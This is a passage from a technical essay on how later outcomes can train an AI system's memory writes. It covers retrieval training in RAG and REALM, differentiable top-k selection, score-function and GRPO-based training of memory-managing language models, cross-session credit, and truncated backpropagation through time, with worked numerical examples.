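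The parameters that produce the saved keys and values are still trained, because the same layer uses those keys and values for attention within the current piece. Training therefore adjusts these parameters according to how useful the keys and values are over the next few hundred tokens, but the model then retrieves them from stores of up to 262,000 tokens. Older entries also go stale as the parameters change. Training from scratch with a large store sometimes worked less well than starting with 8,192 entries and enlarging the store later, and Wu and colleagues suspect staleness was the cause.

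Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the loss a path through the scores. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a text generator to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In one version, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is an average over the retrieved passages *z*:

$$p(y\mid x) \approx \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z).$$

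The weight $p(z\mid x)$ grows with the passage's score. A small change in a score therefore changes the answer's probability even when the same passages are selected, so that probability has a useful derivative with respect to the score.

A slightly earlier system, REALM, used the same kind of average. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, worked out how the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ changes each passage's score:

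$$r(z) = \left[\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)} - 1\right] p(z\mid x).$$

Suppose three notes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 with either of the first two notes and 0.6 with the third. The weighted average is 0.2, and the three values of *r* are −0.25, −0.15 and +0.40. Training raises the third note's score and lowers the other two, because only the third note leads to a higher probability than the average.

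The score is an inner product, so this signal can pass to the query encoder, the document encoder or both. Lewis and colleagues passed it only to the query encoder, because changing the document encoder would have meant repeatedly rebuilding the index and they got strong results without doing so. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, RAG answered 44.5% of test questions exactly right, compared with 40.4% for REALM. This is poor evidence that freezing the document encoder doesn't reduce accuracy, since RAG also used a different generator and started from a retriever trained on labelled examples. *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021) describes an extension that also trains the document encoder.

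REALM trained both encoders during its main training, and a background process re-embedded all 13 million passages about every 500 steps. Between refreshes, the program used the slightly outdated index only to choose candidates, then recomputed their scores with the current parameters. When Guu and colleagues made the index 30 times staler, accuracy on development questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the 31.3% of a baseline that skipped this training. For the final training on questions, they too built the index once and kept the document encoder fixed. The computation needed to rebuild the index remains an issue, and *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids it by training against a fixed index of the tokens in each document.

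Neural Episodic Control (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017), an agent for Atari games, also updates its stored entries directly. It has a separate store for each action. A network computes a key from the screen, and each key is stored with a value that estimates future reward. To evaluate an action, the agent takes a weighted average of the values at the 50 nearest keys. If the same key comes up again, the agent moves the stored value part of the way towards the new estimate. At a rate of 0.5, a stored value of 10 and a new estimate of 20 give 15. Backpropagation also adjusts the stored keys and values, along with the network that computes the keys.

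After 10 million frames of play, the agent's median score across 57 games was 54.6% on a scale where 100% is human performance. Prioritised replay, a method without such a store, had reached only 22.4%, but it had overtaken the agent by 40 million frames. The agent stores every experience rather than learning when to write, because Pritzel and colleagues expected learning this to be slow. In their experiments, a new entry's value included the rewards from the next 100 steps. Later outcomes also correct the contents of the store and train the network that computes its keys, but the rules for adding entries and calculating their first values are fixed.

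### Making the selection differentiable

RAG's weighted average trains the scores of passages that the search has already selected. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, point out that this teaches a system how to weight its selection but gives no direct signal about what to select. In the earlier example of three notes, if *k* = 2 and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the useful note ranks third and drops out. The remaining two are equally unhelpful, so both values of *r* are zero and none of the scores change.

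One remedy is to replace the hard choice with a smooth one during training. A relaxed top-k gives each item a fractional weight, with the weights adding up to *k*. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues build the selection as a sequence of decisions to take or skip an item, then smooth the comparison inside each decision. Smoothing with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, gives every item a weight above zero. Other ways of smoothing can give some items a weight of exactly zero. This excludes those items from the selection, but a small change in one of their scores may then have no effect, as with the slots outside SAM's selection.

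A perturbed top-k adds random noise to the scores and averages the selections over many draws. Suppose two notes have scores 0.2 apart and *k* is 1. Without noise, the higher-scoring note is always selected. With Gumbel noise, a common choice, the lower-scoring note is selected 45% of the time, and raising its score by 0.1 increases this to 47.5%. The average changes smoothly with the scores even though each draw is a hard choice. *Gumbel Reranking* (2025) combines this noise with a relaxed top-k to train a reranker, a model that rescores the results of a first search, using only the language model's loss.

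*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the straight-through estimator, which is also used to work around rounding. It makes a hard selection in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a soft selection in the backward pass. Suppose two entries hold 2 and 6 and have soft weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If only the top entry is selected (*k* = 1), the forward pass returns 2. The backward pass differentiates the weighted average, which is 3.6, so the derivative with respect to the second entry's score is 0.4 × (6 − 3.6) = 0.96. If the answer needed a larger number, gradient descent would raise that score, even though the second entry contributed nothing to the output.

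Gong and colleagues keep the hard selection but make it random during training. The program samples a set of items and compares the loss with the average loss on the other examples in the batch, and training raises the probability of sets that do better. This reward-based term can be noisy, so they add it to the ordinary gradient with an adjustable weight. If the program drew two of the three notes according to their weights, without replacement, it would include the useful note about 49% of the time, which would give training a chance to reinforce that choice. In a synthetic test, their method was more than 20% more accurate at picking the single best item than methods that left out the reward-based term or approximated it.

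These techniques work best on a short list of candidates. Gong and colleagues note that relaxed selections typically require processing every candidate, which is impractical for a store with millions of entries. Even a fully differentiable reranker learns nothing about a note that the first search did not return.

### Why better search does not train the writer

An entry in a text store has an address (its embedding) and contents (its words). The write rule covers both what an agent writes and where, so it includes REALM's document encoder. A later loss trains the encoder to place a passage where it will be retrieved for the right questions. The words come from Wikipedia, and no parameters in REALM determine them.

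The same division holds when an agent writes its own notes. Suppose Friday's note mentions the crash but omits the build number, and Monday's answer is wrong as a result. If another note would have helped more, training the search lowers the score of Friday's note for similar questions. That is a sensible correction to the search, but it doesn't change the model and prompt that omitted the build number, so the next note may well omit it too. Search training helps even less when the assistant should have written a note and didn't, because there is no score to adjust.

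The term "end-to-end" can obscure which parts of these systems are trained. Lewis and colleagues call RAG's training end-to-end, although the document encoder stays fixed throughout. CLaRa's second stage also trains its search and generator end-to-end while the component that produces the stored entries stays frozen.

CLaRa uses a compressor to turn each document into a small set of vectors, which the generator reads directly. Without discrete words in between, a gradient could pass from the answer through the selected vectors to the compressor. But He and colleagues freeze the compressor once retrieval enters the training, because encoding the whole collection again would take too much computation. Before that, they train it with questions and paraphrases based on 2 million Wikipedia documents. A generator has to answer from the compressed vectors, so the compressor learns from how well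 the generator can use its output.

The index itself can be trained through a discrete step. *Differentiable Geometric Indexing for End-to-End Generative Retrieval* (2026) concerns systems that give every item a code and retrieve the item by generating its code. Choosing a code normally involves picking the highest-scoring option, which requires a stop-gradient during training. The paper's method uses a soft choice instead, so the retrieval loss reaches the encoder that determines the codes. Training can then change how the system indexes the items, but the items themselves are given.

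### How research agents decide what to store

Many published agents do not use later outcomes to train the choice of what to store. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory Type Varies* that most research on sorting memories by type relies on handmade categories or basic prompts. Their system, MemoType, stores conversations and has one trained component on the writing side, a small language model that labels each memory as an event, a personal fact or general knowledge. The labels determine how the system indexes and searches a memory, so this model is a learned part of the write rule. The researchers trained it to match the labels in 6,000 annotated examples and did not train it on whether a memory later helped to answer a question. A prompted language model does much of the remaining work, such as generating questions that a personal memory could answer.

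The language model in such a system can summarise a conversation because it has been trained extensively, but that training had other purposes. If a developer notices that the summaries leave out build numbers, they can reword the prompt, but then the developer has done the credit assignment.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from later outcomes while its write rule stays fixed. After each task, a frozen language model condenses what happened into a script of three to five steps, or writes a reflection if the task failed. A frozen encoder then embeds this note. Each note also has a number that estimates how valuable it is to retrieve, and the search combines this number with the note's similarity to the current task. Task results adjust only these numbers.

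MemQ passes credit back over several generations of notes. When the agent writes a note, the system records which older notes the agent had retrieved for that task. Suppose note A was in use when the agent wrote B, and B was in use when it wrote C. If C later helps with a task, C's value receives the full update, B's receives a fraction of it (say 0.5), and A's receives the square of that fraction (0.25). Across five benchmarks of interaction, coding and agent tasks, MemQ's average success on held-out tasks was 2.53 percentage points above the best baseline.

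An old note in MemQ can gain value from an outcome several tasks later, even if the agent didn't retrieve it for that task. The agent becomes more likely to retrieve the note, but no more likely to write others like it, because neither the language model nor its prompt has changed. Retrieval does affect writing indirectly, since the notes the agent retrieves influence how it carries out a task, and its next note describes what it did. Liao and colleagues contrast their approach with recent systems that use reinforcement learning to train the network that carries out memory operations, which can include writing.

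## Training memory writes by reward when no gradient passes

An agent can learn what to write to memory from later rewards even when the memory is not differentiable, such as a text file. The training program needs a record of what the agent chose to write, the probability the agent gave that choice, and a reward for the outcome. It then makes choices that led to high rewards more likely and those that led to low rewards less likely.

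### The score-function estimator

Suppose an agent with parameters $\theta$ writes *w* with probability $p_\theta(w)$, and a reward $R(w)$ arrives later. Files, searches and other programs may come between the two. They affect the reward, but they do not depend on $\theta$. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\,R(w).$$

Only the probabilities in this sum change with $\theta$, so only they need a derivative. But the sum covers every note the agent could write, which is far too many to try. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ turns the gradient into an average over the notes the agent actually tends to write:

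$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_w R(w)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(w) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(w)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w)\bigr].$$

The agent writes one note, and the training program waits for the reward and multiplies it by the gradient of the note's log-probability. This method, called the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average, though any single estimate may be far off. The reward enters as a plain number, so nothing after the write has to be differentiable.

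The smallest example is a one-bit write. The agent writes 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and a later reader earns a reward of 1 if it finds a 1 and 0 if it doesn't. A single parameter, the logit $\ell$, sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, so *p* is 0.5 when $\ell = 0$. At that value, the derivative of the write's log-probability with respect to $\ell$ is $1-p = 0.5$ when the agent writes 1 and $-p = -0.5$ when it writes 0. Multiplying the derivative by the reward gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for a run that writes 1 and −0.5 × 0 = 0 for a run that writes 0. The two runs are equally likely, so the mean estimate is 0.25.

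This matches the true gradient, because the expected reward is *p* and its derivative with respect to the logit is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The reward can therefore train the write through the probability of storing the bit, even though the stored bit itself has no useful derivative.

The debugging assistant could learn from Monday's session in the same way. The program would have to keep Friday's prompt and note, attach Monday's result to them, and differentiate the note's log-probability. Unlike search training, this can also correct an omission, but only if the agent sometimes writes the missing note during training. If it writes a useful note in only one run out of a thousand, the other 999 runs give a gradient estimate of zero. If it never writes one, it can't learn that doing so would help.

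### Why a shared reward is noisy

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce the noise. With a baseline of 0.5, the one-bit agent's two estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so each run now gives the exact gradient. A baseline that doesn't depend on the choice leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average gradient of the log-probability zero.

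A baseline helps less when many choices share a reward. Suppose the agent makes 101 independent one-bit writes, and the reward is the number of 1s the reader finds. The baseline is 50.5. For any one write, the gradient estimate is its own correct contribution of 0.25, plus a random +0.25 or −0.25 from each of the other 100 writes. These random terms average zero, but their sum has a standard deviation of 2.5, ten times the signal. Averaging 100 runs only reduces the noise to the size of the signal.

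The variance of the score-function gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of other writes. The estimator uses only the total reward, so it credits a write for whatever else went well in the same run. Backpropagation avoids this problem because it computes each write's own effect on the loss. If each point of reward could be traced to a particular write, training could reward each write separately and remove the noise. Even without that information, training can ignore any reward that arrived before a write, since the write can't have caused it.

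### An early test on discrete tapes

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, replaced the blurred addressing of the Neural Turing Machine with heads that occupy one position at a time. Their model, the RL-NTM, has an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, the controller randomly chooses whether to move the input and memory heads back, forward or not at all. It also chooses whether to advance the output head and so commit to a prediction.

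The score-function estimator trained the model's choices of where to write, with the log-probability of the correct output symbols as the reward. Because the memory cells held vectors of real numbers, backpropagation could train what the controller wrote in them.

The model learned five tasks that involved rearranging symbols: copying a sequence, removing duplicates, reversing a sequence, repeating a sequence two or three times, and reversing a sequence when the input head could only move forward. Only the last task used the memory tape. The model had to store each symbol on the tape as it moved through the input, then move back along the tape to read the symbols in reverse.

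With a standard LSTM controller, the model learned only copying and removing duplicates. The other three tasks required a special controller with built-in connections for copying the input to memory and the memory to the output. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledge that this design wouldn't help with many other tasks. Even with these connections, the model failed at long addition, and at repeated copying when the input head could only move forward. It sorted sequences reasonably well, but its improvised method relied heavily on the controller's internal memory.

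Training also needed a curriculum, without which the model solved only very short sequences. The researchers found three ways of reducing noise crucial: ignoring earlier rewards, subtracting a baseline, and training a second LSTM to predict that baseline after reading the whole input. The noise also made the code hard to check, because comparing the estimated gradient with the true one would have taken billions of samples on a tiny problem. Instead, they listed every possible sequence of actions and weighted each by its probability, which revealed that their early implementations were wrong.

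The experiments show that reward can teach a network to use a discrete memory, but the problems were very simple and the network had a lot of help. They don't compare the network with another model using the same tapes, so they don't show how much harder learning from reward was than learning through a differentiable memory.

### Combining derivatives with rewards

The RL-NTM is one case of a general rule that Schulman, Heess and colleagues published in 2015, in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. A stochastic computation graph is a diagram of a calculation in which some steps are ordinary functions and others are random choices. If *C* is the total loss, the gradient of its expected value is

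$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[C] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_w C_w\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w) \;+\; \nabla_\theta C\,\Bigr].$$

The first term accounts for the random choices, and $C_w$ is the part of the loss that comes after choice *w* and can depend on it. The second term is the ordinary derivative of the loss with the sampled choices held fixed. The rule requires the choices' probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the parameters, and it requires derivatives along any path from a parameter to the loss that contains no random choice. It does not require derivatives along the part of a path that follows a random choice.

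Suppose the agent from the first worked example still stores *m* = *a* × 1, with *a* = 0.5, but now picks one of two slots at random. The reader only ever reads the first slot. If the agent picks the first slot, the loss is 0.125 and its derivative with respect to *a* is −0.5. If it picks the second, the reader gets 0, the loss is 0.5 and the derivative is 0. The average derivative is −0.25.

The first term gives the gradient for the choice of slot. If the agent picks the first slot with probability 0.5, the two gradient estimates for the logit are 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625 and 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. Their average is about −0.094, so raising the probability of the first slot lowers the expected loss. The same later error trains both parameters, using reward for the logit and a derivative for the other parameter.

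In the Differentiable Neural Computer's block puzzle, the random choices came after the memory, so derivatives could carry credit back through it. With a text note, the random choices happen during the write. Ordinary derivatives can still train the model that reads the note, but only the first term remains for training the writer.

### Language models that manage a memory

Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which builds on the score-function estimator and takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. A run's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four runs receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Standard GRPO applies a run's advantage to every token the model generated in it. If all four runs receive the same reward, every advantage is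 zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* notes that this often happens with memory tasks whose answers are scored only as right or wrong.

Memory-R1 and Mem-α, both from 2025, trained language models to edit an external memory. In Memory-R1, one model decides whether to add, update or delete an entry or leave the memory unchanged, and another filters the retrieved entries and answers questions. Both models receive a reward based on the quality of the final answer. This makes improvements hard to interpret, because training the second model can raise the score even if the stored entries are no better.

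On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, Memory-R1 scored 43.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The best system without training, MemoryOS, scored 34.6, and Mem0, another widely used design, scored 30.6. All three used a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Mem-α trains a model to build a memory with several components. Its reward depends on whether later answers are correct, whether each operation is correctly formatted and makes sense, and how compact the memory is. The checks on individual operations can distinguish malformed writes from valid ones, but every action still receives the same score for correct answers. In both systems, credit reaches only the memory operations in the same training example as the question.

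### Credit across sessions

GRPO assumes that the runs it compares faced the same situation. With a persistent memory, this is no longer true once the runs write different things. Suppose two runs store the same note in session 2, but only one of them stored a fact in session 1 that the final question requires. The run without that fact gets a lower reward, and GRPO penalises its session-2 note even though the note was just as good.

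*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second comparison. The program first runs whole conversations several times and tests the final memory with questions. It assigns each question to the session that contained the evidence for the answer, so each session gets its own reward. For a random selection of sessions, it then restores the memory saved just before the session and reruns only that session several times. Because these reruns start from the same memory, differences in their rewards come from what happened in that session. This applies Zhang's restored-state comparison to memory writes.

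The system trains one 7-billion-parameter model both to extract facts from the conversation and to decide whether to insert, update or delete memory entries. A separate model answers the questions and stays fixed during this training. Training starts with conversations of up to 8 sessions, then increases the limit to 16 and finally 32. The final outcome can therefore be used to train a write made up to 31 sessions earlier, while the local reruns base their reward only on answers to the session's own questions immediately after the write.

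Memory-R2, trained on only two of LoCoMo's conversations, scored 50.6 F1 on the benchmark, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1. But the two systems also differ in architecture and training schedule, so comparing versions of Memory-R2 gives better evidence about credit assignment. With a larger answering model, the full system scored 49.7 and a version using standard GRPO scored 46.6. The share of required evidence missing from memory was 6.7% for the full system and 10.2% for the GRPO version. The fairer comparisons used in training therefore appear to help, but by only about 3 points.

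Increasing the length gradually mattered far more. Without this, the F1 score fell to 24.1, and 46.5% of the required evidence was missing. When the model was trained directly on 32 sessions, validation F1 reached 0.47 before falling to 0.27. A credit path over 32 sessions therefore helps little unless the model has first learned to manage memory over shorter spans.

Yan and colleagues also trained each role separately. Training only the manager gave an F1 score of 45.3, while training only the extractor gave 28.3. These figures suggest that management suffers more than fact extraction when left untrained, although Yan and colleagues conclude the reverse.

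The reward formula can still penalize the wrong session. Suppose session 3 stores the user's address and session 20 deletes it. A final question about the address is assigned to session 3, so a wrong answer lowers that session's reward even though it stored the address. Session 20 gets no penalty from that question, and rerunning it doesn't help, because the program scores the reruns only on questions about session 20.

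### Smaller units of credit

Hy-Memory divides conversations into chunks of about ten turns, where a turn is one request and its response. A chunk is shorter than a session and can include several writes. Training processes up to five consecutive chunks at a time. Eight runs start from identical copies of the memory, make their writes for all the chunks, and then answer questions using what they stored.

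Some questions test whether facts from one chunk can still be recovered, including exact names and numbers. Others test whether the model stored something it should have left out, such as a greeting. For questions that require information from several chunks, a judge model compares the answer with a list of facts from each chunk and credits each chunk separately. If a question asks for a deadline from chunk 1 and a budget from chunk 4, and the answer gets only the deadline right, chunk 1 can receive full credit and chunk 4 none. The model is also penalized for storing too much.

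The program compares the eight runs chunk by chunk, so it can reinforce a run's writes in chunk 2 while discouraging its writes in chunk 4. The answering model and the judge stay fixed, so better reading can't hide poor writing. The runs have the same memory only before the first chunk. After that, their different writes make the comparison less fair, as in standard GRPO, but for at most five chunks. The program then starts all the next runs from the highest-scoring run's memory.

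Credit also stops at this point. The five chunks may come from more than one session, but they cover only about 50 turns. This is the credit horizon, the longest delay after which an outcome can still train a write, even when the training data runs to many sessions. A mistake from an earlier group of chunks stays in memory and can spoil later answers, but those answers no longer train the model on that mistake.

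*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* reports an average score of 55.5% across four memory frameworks and six benchmarks, compared with 54.6% for the much larger commercial model Claude Opus 5 and 47.7% for the model before this training. In EverMemOS, a framework not used in training, the scores were 56.9%, 54.0% and 51.0%, respectively. The tests used a fixed 20% of each benchmark, and the lead over Claude Opus 5 was only 0.01 to 0.02 points in two of the frameworks.

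These results don't show how much the chunk-level credit contributed. The model had also learned to imitate a stronger model's choices before the reward-based stage, and the researchers didn't test a version that shared the reward equally among chunks. Their method also credits a chunk whenever the answer contains its facts, even if the answer would have been the same without that chunk's writes, for example because the facts were already in memory.

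### Faithful notes and missing facts

A run can fail even when the agent's memory writes are good. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that receive the same outcome reward. In the first, a search tool returns false evidence and the agent records it faithfully. In the second, the tool returns the right evidence but the agent's note leaves out a key fact. Both runs end with a wrong answer, but only the second note is bad, so penalising both would also discourage faithful recording.

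HiMPO builds on *MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for agents that replace their history with a short summary at each step. MemPO gives each summary its own reward, based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after reading it, so a summary can earn credit well before the final answer. The method subtracts a similar measure for the steps before the summary from this reward, then adds the resulting advantage to the run's overall advantage, but only for the summary's tokens.

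MemPO helped most on longer tasks. On tasks that combined two questions, its F1 score was 56.5, compared with 54.6 for an agent trained with GRPO and no summaries. On tasks that combined ten, the scores were 24.2 and 11.0. Averaged over tasks of different lengths, MemPO used about 27% as many tokens. Part of this advantage comes from having summaries at all, rather than from rewarding them separately.

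HiMPO instead bases the reward on how likely the correct answer is with the new summary compared with the previous one, keeping the question and the latest tool result the same. For example, if the average log-probability of the answer's tokens is −2.0 with the old summary and −2.6 with the new one, the new summary has a utility of −0.6, which suggests that it lost something useful. When the tool result is false, it is present on both sides of the comparison, so repeating it in the summary changes little and a faithful note should have a utility near zero.

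The same design may also miss some omissions. If the agent fails to record a fact from the latest tool result, that result is still visible during the comparison, so the omission may not make the answer seem less likely. The method should better detect the loss of a fact that was in the previous summary and is no longer visible elsewhere.

HiMPO then compares each utility with those of other runs at the same step. It gives this signal more weight when a second measure agrees with it. The second measure is how likely the model would have been to write the summary if it had known the correct answer. HiMPO can also pass some credit back from later summaries to earlier ones, since a fact may become useful only after the agent finds another.

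On the benchmark that combines several questions, HiMPO had an average F1 score of 40.2, compared with 37.6 for MemPO. A separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model measured the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. HiMPO scored 49.8%, MemPO scored 45.1%, and ordinary outcome rewards, which give summaries no separate credit, scored 43.1%. HiMPO's comparison of the old summary with the new one scored 47.3% on its own, so it accounted for most of the improvement over outcome rewards in this test.

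Yan and colleagues also tested the two cases. When they corrupted the tool's results but kept the summaries faithful, the separate credit assigned to those summaries was 42% as large as under MemPO, or 58% after adjusting for runs with correct results. When they removed a summary step, HiMPO located the fault 68% of the time, compared with 41%. In another test on 250 runs, they replaced individual summaries with the previous version. Replacing the summary with the highest credit lowered the F1 score (0 to 1) by 0.030, while replacing a random one lowered it by 0.011. Across all the replacements, the correlation between credit and effect was only 0.16.

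HiMPO reduces the penalty on a faithful summary in a failed run but doesn't remove it, because every summary also receives the run's overall advantage. Training requires the correct answer, and the researchers tested the method only on search and question answering. In both HiMPO and MemPO, rewards reach earlier summaries only within a single task, so success in one task doesn't train a summary written in another. MemPO's training capped each task at 16 rounds of interaction.

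### Credit along a chain of notes

MemQ passes credit between tasks, from the notes the agent retrieved to the older notes behind them. Each note *m* has a value $Q(m)$, and a task with reward *R* that produces a new note gives every retrieved note an error of

$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m).$$

The middle term estimates how useful the new note will be, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much that estimate counts. An ancestor *d* generations before the retrieved note receives the same error multiplied by $(\gamma\lambda)^d$, where $\lambda$ controls how quickly credit fades. The new note starts with the average value of the notes the agent retrieved for the task.

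Suppose the agent retrieves only note C, which descends from B, which descends from A. All three have a value of 0.4, the task succeeds with a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.625. The error is 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.92. With a learning rate of 0.1, C's value rises by 0.092, B's by 0.046 and A's by 0.023. The program collects these updates during a pass through the tasks and applies them at the end, limiting the size of any single change.

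In the five-benchmark comparison by Liao and colleagues, MemQ averaged 56.2% success on held-out tasks, compared with 53.2% for MemRL, which updates only the notes retrieved for the current task, and 48.5% for an agent without memory. Better evidence that the longer credit path helps comes from setting $\lambda$ to zero in MemQ, which stops the error from reaching earlier generations. This lowered held-out success by 8.6 percentage points on a coding benchmark, 4.4 on function calling and 4.9 on data science.

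Giving distant notes more credit didn't always help. On the coding benchmark, success during training peaked at a $\gamma$ of about 0.5 and fell sharply at 0.9. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, where past procedures are less useful, MemQ beat the best alternative by less than 1 point on held-out questions. The record shows only that the agent retrieved a note before writing another, so an irrelevant note can gain value from its descendants' success.

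MemQ can pass credit across any number of sessions, subject to a limit on generations, but its language model stays frozen, so later outcomes can't change its write rule. Memory-R2 passes credit across only 32 sessions, but within that span a later outcome can change how the model writes to memory.

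## Truncated backpropagation and how far ahead a write is trained to serve

When gradients pass through a memory, truncation usually sets the credit horizon. Full backpropagation through time has to store the states of the whole sequence and can't update any parameters until the sequence ends. *Empirical Results for Adjusting Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2025), a study of neural networks for audio effects, describes the usual compromise of splitting a long sequence into shorter ones and updating the parameters after each, while carrying the network's state into the next.

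The full gradient of a loss at step *t* has one term for every earlier step *k*. Truncation keeps only the recent terms:

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \theta} \approx \sum_{k=t-K}^{t} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here *K* is the longest delay that training takes into account. A write made more than *K* steps before the loss gets no credit, however much the loss depended on it.

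Tallec and Ollivier (2017) point out in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* that a truncated gradient is biased because it favours short delays, so averaging over more data doesn't remove the bias. The score-function estimator, by contrast, is noisy but correct on average.

### Separate and overlapping windows

Suppose a program trains in separate four-step windows, the first covering steps 1 to 4 and the second steps 5 to 8. At the end of each window, it discards any derivative that would have arrived from later steps, so "no sensitivity crosses from one window to the next" (*Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models*, 2026). A write at step 4 therefore gets no credit from any later step, while a write at step 5 can get credit from steps 6 to 8.

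Suppose the two-parameter agent sees a fact at step 3 and a question about it at step 6. The window boundary falls between them, so the write receives no gradient from the question. The agent sees another fact at step 5 and a question about it at step 8. The delay is again three steps, but the fact and the question lie in the same window, so this write does receive gradient. With the earlier numbers, each write contributes −0.5 to the full derivative for *a*. The full gradient is −1.0 and the truncated one is −0.5, so a step of size 0.2 raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.7.

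Both writes use the same *a*, so the next time the agent sees a fact at step 3, it will write 0.6 and give a better answer at step 6, even though no such case has trained it. The position of the boundary slows learning for three-step delays but does not prevent it. A delay of four or more steps never fits in a window of four, so outcomes that far away never train the write.

Separate windows also underweight the longer delays that fit inside them. If facts turn up at random positions, a four-step window captures three quarters of one-step delays, half of two-step delays and a quarter of three-step delays. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, use overlapping windows to avoid this. With a length of four, their program still moves forward four steps at a time but backpropagates over eight, so the gradient from every loss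 reaches back at least four steps. Running a separate backward pass for each loss would make every gradient reach back exactly the same distance, but would repeat much of the computation. Even a reach of three steps would then let the question at step 6 train the write at step 3.

Schiller and Müller (2026), in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property*, separate the steps whose contributions go into an update from a wider context around them. To update on the writes at steps 1 to 4, a program could run to step 7 and include every loss up to that point, leaving the writes at steps 5 to 7 for the next update. Every write would then get credit from at least three later steps.

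Their analysis covers both ends of the context. If it runs from step *r* to step *s*, the error in the contribution of step *t* is at most

$$K_P\,\rho^{\,t-r} + K_F\,\rho^{\,s-t},$$

where $K_P$ and $K_F$ are constants and $\rho$ is below 1. The first term comes from starting with a blank state instead of the one that earlier inputs would have produced, and it vanishes if the program starts from the correct state. The second comes from the missing later losses. The proof assumes that the influence of an old state fades exponentially. A memory that keeps a fact unchanged until someone asks for it breaks that assumption, so the bound doesn't cover the writes with the longest useful lives.

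### Trained delays and useful delays

In the audio method, gradients reach back at most one short sequence, but the state carries over through several sequences before a reset. With five sequences of four steps each, a write at step 1 can still help at step 20, but only outcomes within three steps, the credit horizon, train it. How long after a write the rule still helps depends on how long the memory keeps its contents and on whether the writes that help soon also help later.

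This second delay can be much longer than the first. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, trained LSTMs to read a sequence and reproduce it several times. The network solved episodes of up to 5 steps with backpropagation over three steps, up to 19 with four, and up to 23 with five. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, explain that such learning is possible because the state may still contain earlier observations when the loss arrives, and training can improve how the network uses them.

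Training on short delays can't teach a network to store information that is needed only after long ones, though. Suppose that in training, a network needs build numbers within three steps of seeing them, but needs error codes only after ten. Training with a truncation window between those lengths can teach it to store build numbers, which will still help if a question about one comes later. But it doesn't train the network to store error codes, and if memory capacity is limited, it may even train the network to overwrite them.

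Tallec and Ollivier built a system of 23 units in a row, in which a parameter θ has opposite short-term and long-term effects. At each step, every unit keeps half its value and takes on half the value of its right-hand neighbour. The system then adds θ to the ten leftmost units and subtracts it from the other thirteen. The task is to bring the leftmost unit to 1.

Increasing θ raises the leftmost unit's value at first, then lowers it once the negative contributions have travelled along the row. The derivative of that value with respect to θ is +10 if we count only the last ten steps, but −6 if we count all of them. Truncated training can therefore push θ in the wrong direction, and a smaller learning rate slows this movement without correcting it.

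In Tallec and Ollivier's tests, training diverged with windows of 10 and 100 steps and converged with windows of 200. Even 100 steps weren't enough for a row of 23 units, because contributions take about two steps to move one place and many of the losses in a long window are near its start, so they reach back only a short way. A write rule could fail in the same way if storing a detail helps with the next answer but crowds out something the agent needs later.

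### Truncation and vanishing gradients

A gradient that is multiplied by 0.9 at each step retains about 0.5% of its size after 50 steps. It still has a direction, so its effects over many similar examples can add up to a noticeable change. If truncation cuts the gradient off after 40 steps, a write made 50 steps earlier receives none, however many examples are used in training.

Shrinking gradients and truncation need different fixes. Leaving a memory slot unchanged keeps the gradient through it from shrinking, but the gradient still stops at the end of the truncation window. Lengthening the window lets in gradients from further away without preventing them from shrinking.

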